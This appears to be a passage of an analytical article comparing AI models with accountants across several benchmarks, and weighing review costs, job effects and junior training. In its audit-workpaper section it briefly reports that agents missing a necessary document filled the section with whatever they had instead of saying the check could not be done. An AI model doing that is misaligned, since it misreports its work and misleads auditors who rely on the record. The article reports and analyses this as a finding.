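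Asking for a table may be one thing that made the tasks easier, because the model can see from the rows part of what it needs to find. In the law-firm task, the model had to look for anything that needed correcting and decide for itself what counted. If the request had included a table with a row for "attorney fees to capitalize", the model would have known that such fees existed and looked for them.

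The simplified tasks may also have left out decisions like the one about the donor. If a file states that the donor has agreed in writing, or the request gives the rule for counting room-nights, the task is mostly search and arithmetic. In July, the best models seldom failed at search and apparently never failed at arithmetic.

Mercor could settle much of this by publishing Claude Opus 5's scores on the original versions of the same four tasks. If the model scored about 55% on those as well, the simplification would explain the gap, but if it scored 95%, Mercor had picked four tasks that suited the model.

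### Leaving an agent unsupervised

Benchek and colleagues concluded in July that an agent that is usually but not reliably correct "cannot yet close the books unsupervised". Mercor's current leaderboard page has a similar warning, and the newer scores are consistent with it. Even a much better model would make mistakes, because a close consists of many tasks. A model that got 95% of its tasks completely right would make at least one mistake in a close of 20 tasks about 64% of the time.

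The 12 accountants didn't meet this standard either, so the more practical question is whether a reviewer can find an agent's mistakes without redoing all its work.

Running the agent several times would catch some errors. If it gives three different figures for the same accrual, someone should check the accrual. But if a model misreads a donor's conditions the same way every time, its answers will be consistent and rerunning it won't reveal the mistake. Fable 5 failed a large share of the tasks on all eight attempts, which suggests that repeated mistakes like this could be common.

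The July failures suggest that a reviewer should spend little time checking the arithmetic and much more checking the model's choices, such as which document it accepted as permission and which total it divided by. To judge those choices, the reviewer needs to know the accounting rules and the company.

A good staff accountant would often avoid the problem by asking. One email to the donor, or to whoever deals with donors, would have settled the $15,000 question. The full benchmark doesn't test whether a model would ask, because Mercor left out the tasks that required it.

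## Do other tests of accounting work agree?

Two other tests compare AI models with people on accounting work, and the best models now do at least as well as the people in both. Results are more mixed in three recent tests that have no human score. The best model met 96% of the grading criteria in one, but no model passed more than 11% of the assignments in another.

### Experts choosing between AI and professional work

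OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025 to measure how well AI models do ordinary office work in 44 occupations, including accountants and auditors. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues report in *GDPval* that professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own jobs and supplied a finished version of each. The 220 public tasks take a professional nearly seven hours each on average.

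For the main score, an expert in the occupation compares a model's finished work with a professional's, without an answer key, and picks the better one without being told which is which. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, won or tied 47.6% of these comparisons. The graders may have recognized some of the models, since OpenAI's used a lot of em dashes and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

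Patwardhan and colleagues show the results for accountants and auditors only in a chart. Those results can't be very precise, because the graded set has only five tasks per occupation. If each task had one clear winner, a model exactly as good as the professionals would win at least four of the five about 19% of the time. The spreadsheet figure is probably a better guide, since it draws on many occupations. Claude Opus 4.1 had a 45% win rate on Excel files, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025).

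Scores have risen a lot since then. OpenAI reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, according to LLM Reference's *GDPval*. This figure presumably combines wins and ties, like the 47.6%. The top score on Mercor's *GDPval* leaderboard, which uses the same 220 public tasks, is 79.9%. The two figures may not be comparable, because some testers grade with a model instead of experts to save money. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with one another 71% of the time.

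GDPval's results support Mercor's claim that models are now better than many professionals at well-defined work. GDPval's comparison was also tougher, because its professionals had far more experience than Mercor's 12 accountants and were doing a familiar kind of work.

But a win in GDPval is a weaker result than a perfect table. An expert may prefer a model's spreadsheet despite an error in it, because the professional's has a worse error or is harder to read. A loss can also be fairly harmless. When other experts reviewed the work on which GPT-5 had lost, they most often rated it "acceptable but subpar", and they rated about 29% of it bad or catastrophic.

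The need to check the work also removes most of the models' speed advantage. At the launch, Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported that models could finish the tasks roughly a hundred times faster than experts. Patwardhan and colleagues found that an expert needed 109 minutes on average to assess a model's work. They then estimated the total time if the expert reviews one attempt by GPT-5 and redoes the task whenever the attempt isn't good enough. GPT-5 won 39% of the time, so the expert would redo 61% of the tasks:

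404 ÷ (4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404) ≈ 1.12

A professional working alone takes 404 minutes, and GPT-5 takes 4.5 minutes. An expert with GPT-5 would therefore be only about 12% faster than one without it. With GPT-5.5's 84.9% in the same formula and the other times unchanged, the expert would be about 2.3 times as fast. A better model saves more of the expert's time by reducing the work to redo, but the 109 minutes of review soon become the largest part of the total time.

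### Sorting 2,000 transactions

The Digits test, in which Digits' own competing product came first, covers a single step in bookkeeping, categorizing transactions. For example, if a company's credit card statement shows a $44.80 Uber ride, someone has to choose the right category from the company's list, such as travel or meals.

*Beyond the AI Hype* (Hapke, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Digits hired 12 people to get its human score. The paper calls them "professional accountants" in one place and a mix of experienced accountants and graduating students in another. They worked in groups of three, with each group assigned one of four businesses. All three members of a group classified the same 500 transactions, at an average of 34 seconds per transaction.

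The 12 people chose the right category 79.1% of the time. On 10.4% of the transactions, the three members of the group each chose a different category. In January 2026 the best general-purpose model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, scored 78.8% on the same 2,000 transactions. By June the best model had reached 81%, according to Digits' *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants*.

A lead of two points is much smaller than the 63-point lead in Mercor's study, and another four businesses might have reversed the order. The most likely reason for the difference is that Mercor's accountants and models had folders of files that contained the answers, so whoever read them most thoroughly did best. In the Digits test, both sides got only a short description, an amount and the list of categories. The $44.80 ride might have been a business trip, a cost to bill to a client or an owner's trip home, and reading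 more carefully would not have shown which.

The models did considerably better when Digits gave them tools and more context about the business, with the best one rising from 81% to 87%. The accountants got neither, and an accountant who had kept a company's books for a year would presumably also do much better than 79%.

Newer models haven't improved on the June result. In November, Digits reported that accuracy without ledger history had fallen since June. In its chart that month, only GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored above the accountants, while larger models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored below them. Digits also described its product as 23% more accurate than the best standalone model. If the product still scored 97.8%, the best model scored about 79.5%, almost the same as the accountants.

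Digits benefits if customers believe that general-purpose models have stalled. Still, the result is plausible, because even a more capable model can't work out a fact that nobody gave it. Digits' transactions may also have been easier than most. According to Accounting Today's *Digits says its AI agents can automate 95% of bookkeeping*, they included fewer unusual cases and more repeats than typical company data, which raised every system's scores.

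Models scored higher on the same kind of work in a test by DualEntry, another accounting software company. ERP News reported that in the April 2026 results, models scored over 90% on classifying transactions and writing journal entries but struggled with processes that took several steps. The test has only 13 classification questions and no human score, so it provides little evidence of how models compare with accountants.

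### Matching the entries that companies posted

Crypto Accounting Bench also tests models on single transactions, but gives them much more information about each one. A business that receives $5,000 in a digital currency might have made a sale, earned a trading profit or moved money between two of its own companies, and the $5,000 belongs in a different account in each case.

*Crypto Accounting Bench* (Khattab, Khattab and Ibrahem, 2026) tested 12 models on writing the accounting entries for 118 transactions from the books of seven real organizations. For each transaction, the models saw evidence such as the name of the digital wallet, the other party, and how the organization had recorded similar transactions before. They also got the organization's full list of accounts, typically more than 500. A language model graded each entry on six weighted criteria by comparing it with the one the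 organization had posted.

Gemini 3.7 Flash had the highest average score, 77.4%. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, got 56.8% of transactions entirely right in at least one of three attempts, the highest share of any model. Claude Opus 5, which had a perfect record in the October study, came tenth with an average of 74.3%.

In each model's best attempt at a transaction, 97.8% of the amounts matched, but only 56.3% of the entries used the correct "deciding account", the one that reflects the main accounting decision. Partial credit hides much of this problem. On most transactions, the choice of deciding account was worth 25% of the score and the completeness of the entry another 5%. An entry that correctly treated a payment as an expense but put it in the wrong expense account could still score 70%.

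The answer key records what each organization did rather than what it should have done, so some of the "wrong" answers may be good accounting. Khattab and colleagues point out that US public companies accounted for crypto in widely varying ways between 2013 and 2022. A CPA new to one of these organizations would probably also choose many wrong accounts until a colleague explained its practices.

### Audit workpapers

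Auditors check whether evidence supports the figures in a company's accounts. To check a sale, an auditor might trace it from the ledger to the customer's order, the invoice and the shipping record. The auditor records the checks, the evidence and the conclusions in a spreadsheet called a workpaper.

*FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) has 45 tasks in which agents complete an audit workpaper and 45 in which they correct a finished one. The tasks come from audits of six invented companies, which have an average of 179 files each. Junior auditors do this kind of work, and the instructions are fairly detailed, since each workpaper lists the procedures to carry out. A workpaper passes only if it meets all of the criteria in its rubric, usually about ten.

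Claude Opus 5.5 did best, meeting 95.8% of the criteria, but only 69.2% of its workpapers passed. These figures are consistent because an agent with a 95.8% chance of meeting each of ten criteria will meet all ten only about 65% of the time, if one miss doesn't make another more likely.

Opus 5.5 passed 20 of the 45 workpapers (44.4%) on all eight attempts. If it had the same 69.2% chance of passing every attempt on every workpaper, it would have done this on only about two, so its failures must be concentrated in certain workpapers. An audit firm could find out which kinds of workpaper the agent handles reliably and give it those. A workpaper that passes may still contain errors, because the rubrics check only a sample of what is in it.

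Some of the mistakes resemble the one with the $15,000 donation, in which Claude Fable 5 accepted a program director's report instead of the donor's permission. Agents sometimes checked the money a company was owed against the company's own report when they should have used a bank statement. Auditors want outside evidence because the company's report may be wrong or dishonest. When a necessary document was missing, agents also tended to fill in the section with whatever they had instead of writing that they couldn't do the check.

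Despite these failures, agents could catch many errors. Opus 5.5 reviewed a set of finished workpapers and raised the share that met every criterion from 28.9% to 62.2%. More than a third still failed, so a second agent would reduce a human reviewer's work but not eliminate it.

The results agree with the October study on speed. The auditors on the project estimated that the workpapers would take them 2 to 12 hours, while the agents' median times were 7 to 12 minutes. Huang and colleagues left out the time for senior review and corrections. They also found that agents wrote in fragments and documented too much of how they got an answer, which slows review.

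### The deadline that Anna didn't ask about

Surge AI, which sells training data to AI companies as Mercor does, published *DAYJOB*, a test of tax work, on 27 October 2026. It has 50 assignments in areas such as family tax, partnerships and estates. Agents get a client's request and a median of 30 files, and must deliver a tax return, a review or advice. Clients often leave out important facts or get them wrong. In one assignment, a company that services silos believes it operates only in Alabama, but a log of its crews' jobs shows them working in five states.

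Another client, Anna, moved out of her condo in August 2024. She wants to know whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for her taxes.

US homeowners can usually exclude up to $250,000 of profit from tax when they sell a home they lived in for at least two of the previous five years. Anna qualifies on both dates. But the five-year period moves forward with the date of the sale. If she sells at the end of August 2027, it begins at the end of August 2022 and includes exactly two years of her living there. If she sells a month later, it includes only 23 months, and she could lose the exclusion. On a profit of $200,000, taxed at 15%, that would cost her $30,000.

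OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave Anna the right answer about the two dates but never mentioned the August deadline in five attempts. Claude Opus mentioned it every time. If Anna had sent a table with one row for October and one for January, both models could have filled it in correctly, and they would have scored the same on a rubric based on the table.

A sale planned for January would have to slip by seven months before the deadline mattered. But buyers do pull out, and Anna might wait for a better price if she thinks the date makes no difference. A good tax adviser would mention the deadline because it takes one sentence and missing the deadline could be expensive.

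An accounting firm could probably fix this omission by instructing its agent to list any deadlines that affect its advice. But such instructions only work for problems the firm has anticipated, and the silo company would need a different one.

An attempt passes if it meets at least 95% of the criteria. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest pass rate, 10.8%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 9.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 9.2%. If Surge AI ran every assignment five times, as it did with Anna's, these rates correspond to 27, 24 and 23 passes out of 250, so the three models are effectively tied.

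### Why the scores are so far apart

The table shows the best score of each kind, so the figures in a row may come from different models.

| Test | What the instructions give | Criteria met | Fully correct in one attempt | Fully correct every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October study | A table of results to produce | 100% | 100% | 100% (20 attempts in all) |
| FinancialAuditBench | A list of procedures | 95.8% | 69.2% | 44.4% (eight attempts per task) |
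| Crypto Accounting Bench | One entry to write | 77.4% | – | – |
| APEX-Accounting, July | The output, but usually not the files or method | 56.4% | 9.5% | 2.6% (eight attempts per task) |
| DAYJOB: Tax | A client's request, often with gaps | – | 10.8% (at least 95% of criteria) | – |

Models generally score lower on tests whose instructions leave more for them to work out. This pattern alone isn't strong evidence that the instructions are the cause, because the tests also differ in their subjects, dates and models. An experiment in GDPval is more convincing because it changed only the requests for the same tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the requests to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find certain data in the files. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble working out the missing context.

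In the original version of GDPval, experts rated 89% of the tasks as well specified, and models had their highest win rates on tasks that take a person less than two hours. Mercor's October tasks were also well defined, and most took the accountants three hours or less. Mercor therefore compared people and AI on roughly the kind of work that suited AI best in 2025.

The choice of measure matters almost as much as the work being tested. Opus 5.5's score on the audit workpapers falls from 95.8% to 44.4% if every attempt has to be fully correct. In the October study all three measures were 100%, which is much rarer than a high average. Opus 5.5 always passed 20 of the 45 audit workpapers, so if someone picked four at random, there would be about a 3% chance that all four came from those 20. Luck is therefore a less likely explanation for Claude's result than Mercor's four scenarios being easier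 for AI than typical professional tasks.

GDPval and Digits support Mercor's finding that AI has caught up with people on well-defined tasks, and FinancialAuditBench supports its finding that AI is far faster. None of them shows a lead as large as 63 points. The Digits result suggests that the lead almost disappears when there are no files to search, and GDPval's win rates can't be converted into a difference in accuracy.

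The low scores on tax work are a reason to doubt that AI can take over a client's whole assignment, but they don't show that accountants would do better. Surge AI's experts checked that each task was solvable, which is different from having a typical tax preparer try it. The 95% pass mark is also very demanding. The best result Barton reports for the accountants in the October study was about 90%, so their pass rate would have been zero by that standard.

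## What does the result imply for accountants' jobs?

The study doesn't show that AI can replace accountants. Near the top of the post, Barton writes that the results don't mean accountants are "replaceable", and further down that they don't mean accountants are "fully replaceable". The second claim is easier to defend but much less reassuring. If AI could do a third of every accountant's work, it couldn't fully replace any of them, but a firm with nine accountants might manage with six.

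The effect on accountants' jobs depends on how much of their work resembles Mercor's four tasks, and on what firms do with any time they save. The result is therefore not a verdict on the whole profession, although a Korean news report called it "quite shocking" in its headline.

### The part of the job that Mercor didn't test

Barton expects that communicating with clients, asking the right questions and building up knowledge of a company will become more important as models take over structured work. The forecast is plausible, but the study provides no evidence for it because Mercor didn't measure these skills in the accountants or in Claude.

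Other tests offer accountants only limited reassurance, because one model can succeed where another fails. GPT-6 Astra never warned Anna about the deadline for selling her condo, but Claude Opus did every time.

An accountant's knowledge of a company isn't entirely safe from automation. An accountant who has worked for a hotel for years may know that its laundry supplier always bills a month late. Once someone writes that down, a model can use it at every later close. But somebody still has to notice the pattern, and people may learn a lot about a client from conversations that nobody records.

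### Why a 49-fold saving shrinks

Claude's cost per criterion met was one forty-ninth of the accountants'. A firm's total costs could fall that far, to about $2 for every $100 it spends now, only if its accountants spent all their time on tasks like Mercor's.

Suppose a firm pays an accountant $40 an hour for 160 hours a month. The accountant spends 64 hours preparing reconciliations and schedules, 40 hours reviewing work and 56 hours dealing with clients. In the third column of the table, AI cuts the cost of preparation by a factor of 49 and nothing else changes. In the last column, review also takes 50% longer because nobody at the firm has worked through the files.

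| Work (invented) | Cost now | AI prepares | AI prepares, with more review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | $2,560 | $52 | $52 |
| Review | $1,600 | $1,600 | $2,400 |
| Client contact | $2,240 | $2,240 | $2,240 |
| Total | $6,400 | $3,892 | $4,692 |

The firm saves 39% in the first case and 27% in the second. Even if the AI were free, the firm could save at most 40%, because preparation makes up only 40% of the cost. Computer scientists know this limit as Amdahl's law.

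Using a ratio of 18, which leaves out the effect of the accountants' low scores, instead of 49 hardly matters for this firm. Preparation would cost $142 instead of $52, a difference of about 1% of the original bill. Review time matters much more, because about 63 extra hours would cancel the whole saving.

The 20 extra hours in the table are a guess, but a reasonable one. In OpenAI's GDPval test, experts took an average of 109 minutes to assess work that takes a professional 404 minutes. At that rate, checking 64 hours' worth of preparation would take about 17 hours. Fixing the mistakes would add more time, especially on tasks as hard as those in the full benchmark, which models seldom get entirely right.

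This arithmetic supports Barton's prediction that accounting would become more productive even if models stopped improving. Today's models are already so cheap that a further tenfold price cut would save this firm only another $47 a month. A more accurate model could save it much more by reducing the time people spend on checking and corrections. But the gain will be limited as long as people still review the work and talk to clients.

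The firm also doesn't automatically save the $1,708 in the last column, because an accountant on a fixed salary costs the same with 44 hours to spare. A firm with ten such accountants could serve its existing clients with seven full-time accountants and one part-timer, or it could keep all ten and take on about 38% more clients.

### What happened at firms that use AI

Choi and Xie surveyed 277 accountants and studied records from 79 firms. They found that accountants using AI closed the monthly books 7.5 days sooner, and they also looked at how those accountants spend their time. According to MIT Sloan, the software in their study can classify transactions, summarize contracts and detect anomalies. Claude's job in the October study was broader.

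Accountants who used the software moved about 8.5% of their time from routine data entry to tasks such as business communication and quality assurance. In a 40-hour week, that is about three and a half hours.

Accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients per week than those who didn't (WICPA, *AI can cut monthly financial close time by 7.5 days, study finds*, 2026). They also reported 21% more billable hours (Journal of Accountancy, *Calculating AI's impact on CPAs*).

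If an accountant spent all of the three and a half hours a week on new clients and worked at the same pace as before, they could take on only about 9% more clients, far short of 55%. The 21% higher billable hours explain some of the rest. If both figures describe the same accountants, those who used AI billed about 22% fewer hours per client (1.21 ÷ 1.55 = 0.78). AI may have cut the work each client needs. But AI users may also have smaller clients with simpler books, and an accountant can handle more of those with or without AI.

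The comparison doesn't show that AI caused any of these differences, because the accountants and firms chose whether to use it. An accountant with 30 clients has more reason to try AI than one with 15, so the heavy workload may have come before the AI use. Survey answers also depend on how well people estimate their own time. Company records avoid that problem, but a firm that buys new software may reorganize its monthly close at the same time, and the two effects are hard to separate in the records. The planned *Human + AI in Accounting* experiment would provide better evidence.

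PYMNTS's *Does Gen AI in Accounting Live up to the Hype?* describes the quality of the work as improving, if anything, and human oversight as still essential. One sign of quality was a 12% increase in the number of accounts that firms used to categorize transactions. A firm that once put every trip under "travel" might now separate flights, hotels and meals, which helps a manager see where the money goes. The increase is evidence of greater detail rather than greater accuracy, because having more categories also gives the software more chances to pick the wrong one.

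Choi and Xie conclude that AI could augment accountants rather than replace them. This fits their finding that accountants who used AI billed more hours than those who didn't. The conclusion is less well supported for the profession as a whole, because if AI did let each accountant support 55% more clients, the same number of clients would need about 35% fewer accountants.

Total employment would then depend on where the extra clients came from. Some might be small businesses that could not afford an accountant before, and serving them would add work. Others might come from competing firms that don't use AI. Those firms would lose work and might cut jobs, even while the firms that gained their clients seemed to show that accountants do well alongside AI.

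### ChatGPT for Accounting

On 18 November 2026, seven weeks after Mercor published the study, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Accounting, a product for much of the preparation work in a monthly close. OpenAI describes it as a way to "delegate invoice processing, reconciliation, and reporting to ChatGPT" (quoted in Hardy, 2026, *ChatGPT just joined your accounts team*). Microsoft has also added reconciliations, journal entries and variance commentary to Excel.

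*OpenAI推出AI会计助手，ChatGPT开始帮企业管账了* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes OpenAI's product in more detail. One plugin gives ChatGPT guidance on accounting tasks, while plugins from other companies connect it to accounting software such as QuickBooks, Xero and NetSuite. If a program has no plugin, ChatGPT can operate parts of it through the screen, as a person would.

ChatGPT drafts a ledger entry from an invoice or receipt, suggests an account for it and marks anything doubtful. At month-end it collects bank records, invoices and payments from emails, files and accounting systems, compares them, and writes a report on possible duplicates, missing information and unexplained differences. A company can also save its report templates and review rules for later months, which is one way to write down what an experienced employee knows.

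According to Dynamic Business' *ChatGPT Accounting Plugin for bookkeeping automation*, the plugin separates timing differences from other mismatches when it reconciles a bank account. A check that a supplier hasn't cashed yet is a timing difference that will disappear by itself, while an unrecorded payment needs a correction. The plugin also looks for broken formulas and duplicated entries in month-end workbooks.

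A person still has to approve the entries, calculations and reports. On its general page for finance teams, OpenAI similarly promises to leave final decisions to the finance department. Beliūnas (2026) writes in *ChatGPT for Accounting is coming for the junior accountant* that the connected products Xero, BILL and FreshBooks also block ChatGPT from writing to their ledgers, so someone has to enter the result by other means.

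The amount of work that approval saves or creates depends on how carefully people check the drafts. Suppose ChatGPT drafts 400 entries in a month, and 12 of them are wrong. Glancing at each draft for 30 seconds would take a little over three hours, while spending five minutes comparing each one with the invoice and the contract would take about 33 hours. A person who only glances will see about 32 correct drafts for every wrong one, and may soon approve them out of habit.

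If the model marks doubtful entries, the reviewer can spend the five minutes on those. But this helps only when the model recognizes that an entry is doubtful, and a draft based on a mistake like Claude Fable 5's with the $15,000 donation might look ordinary.

OpenAI published a few customers' estimates of the time they save, and 凤凰网 repeats two of them. A partner at HSP Gruppe, a German accounting and consulting firm, said an analysis of a property investment used to take about nine hours and now takes about two. Lisa Kholdi, a finance manager, expects to save five or six hours a month by using ChatGPT to analyze changes in revenue and the supporting documents.

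The first estimate is a saving of 78% on one task, and the second is a saving of 3% or 4% of a 160-hour month. They come from different people doing different work, and a company presumably picks customers who like its product. Still, they show how a large saving on one task can go with a small saving on a whole job.

### How would juniors learn to review?

Beliūnas argues that ChatGPT for Accounting targets the work that firms use to train junior accountants. If firms hand that work to AI and keep only the people who check it, the people who eventually replace those checkers will never have done the work themselves.

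Preparing reports teaches people where mistakes come from. Someone who has had to decide whether to count a hotel's broken rooms will probably check how a model treated them, and might catch a mistake like GPT-5.6 Sol's in July. The resulting figure may look reasonable to people who have only seen finished reports.

Fewer junior jobs could also mean fewer CPAs later, because every route to a licence in the model state law requires at least a year of professional experience. A firm that stopped hiring beginners in 2027 might not miss them until the early 2030s, when it needed people with five years' experience to run its audits or monthly closes.

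Each firm also has a reason to let other firms train beginners. It pays beginners' salaries and the cost of correcting their mistakes, and then a competitor may hire them away once they are trained. The useful work beginners do offsets some of that cost. If AI does that work for a few dollars, the employer bears much more of the cost of training.

There are good reasons to be less worried. Much preparation work teaches little, since someone who has entered 500 routine invoices won't learn much from the next 500. A junior freed from that work could spend the time on unusual transactions, or sit in on client meetings that used to be for senior staff. Accountants also kept learning their trade after software took over the arithmetic, and few of today's reviewers learned by adding up columns in a paper ledger.

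That comparison is only partly reassuring, because software took over the calculations but left people to decide which document to trust and which rule to apply. AI now makes many of those decisions too, and in July the best models made mistakes on them most often. Reviewers therefore need to be good at making these decisions, which juniors would get less practice in if AI did the work.

But juniors don't have to practise on a real client's books. Mercor's public law-firm tasks come with files and rubrics, so they are close to a ready-made training exercise. A trainee could look for the $23,500 in misplaced attorney fees, check the answer the same afternoon, and then go back to see which document showed the error. In an ordinary job, the mistake might go unnoticed for months. A firm could also ask the trainee to review an AI model's answer to the same task and count how many errors the trainee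 catches.

The October study is weak evidence that the old way of training produces good reviewers. The accountants got most of their experience before AI could do much of this work, and they averaged only 37%. But they were preparing tables rather than reviewing them, and the conditions probably lowered their scores.

Trainees could also prepare some real work themselves before looking at the AI's version, and then explain any differences. In the invented firm above, ten hours of this a month at the same $40 wage would cost $400 per trainee, a little under a quarter of the $1,708 that AI saves on each accountant's work. Most firms could afford that, but they would still risk losing the trainee to a competitor. State licensing boards could reduce this problem by adding some unassisted preparation to the experience they already require, so every firm that trains CPAs would have to provide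 it.
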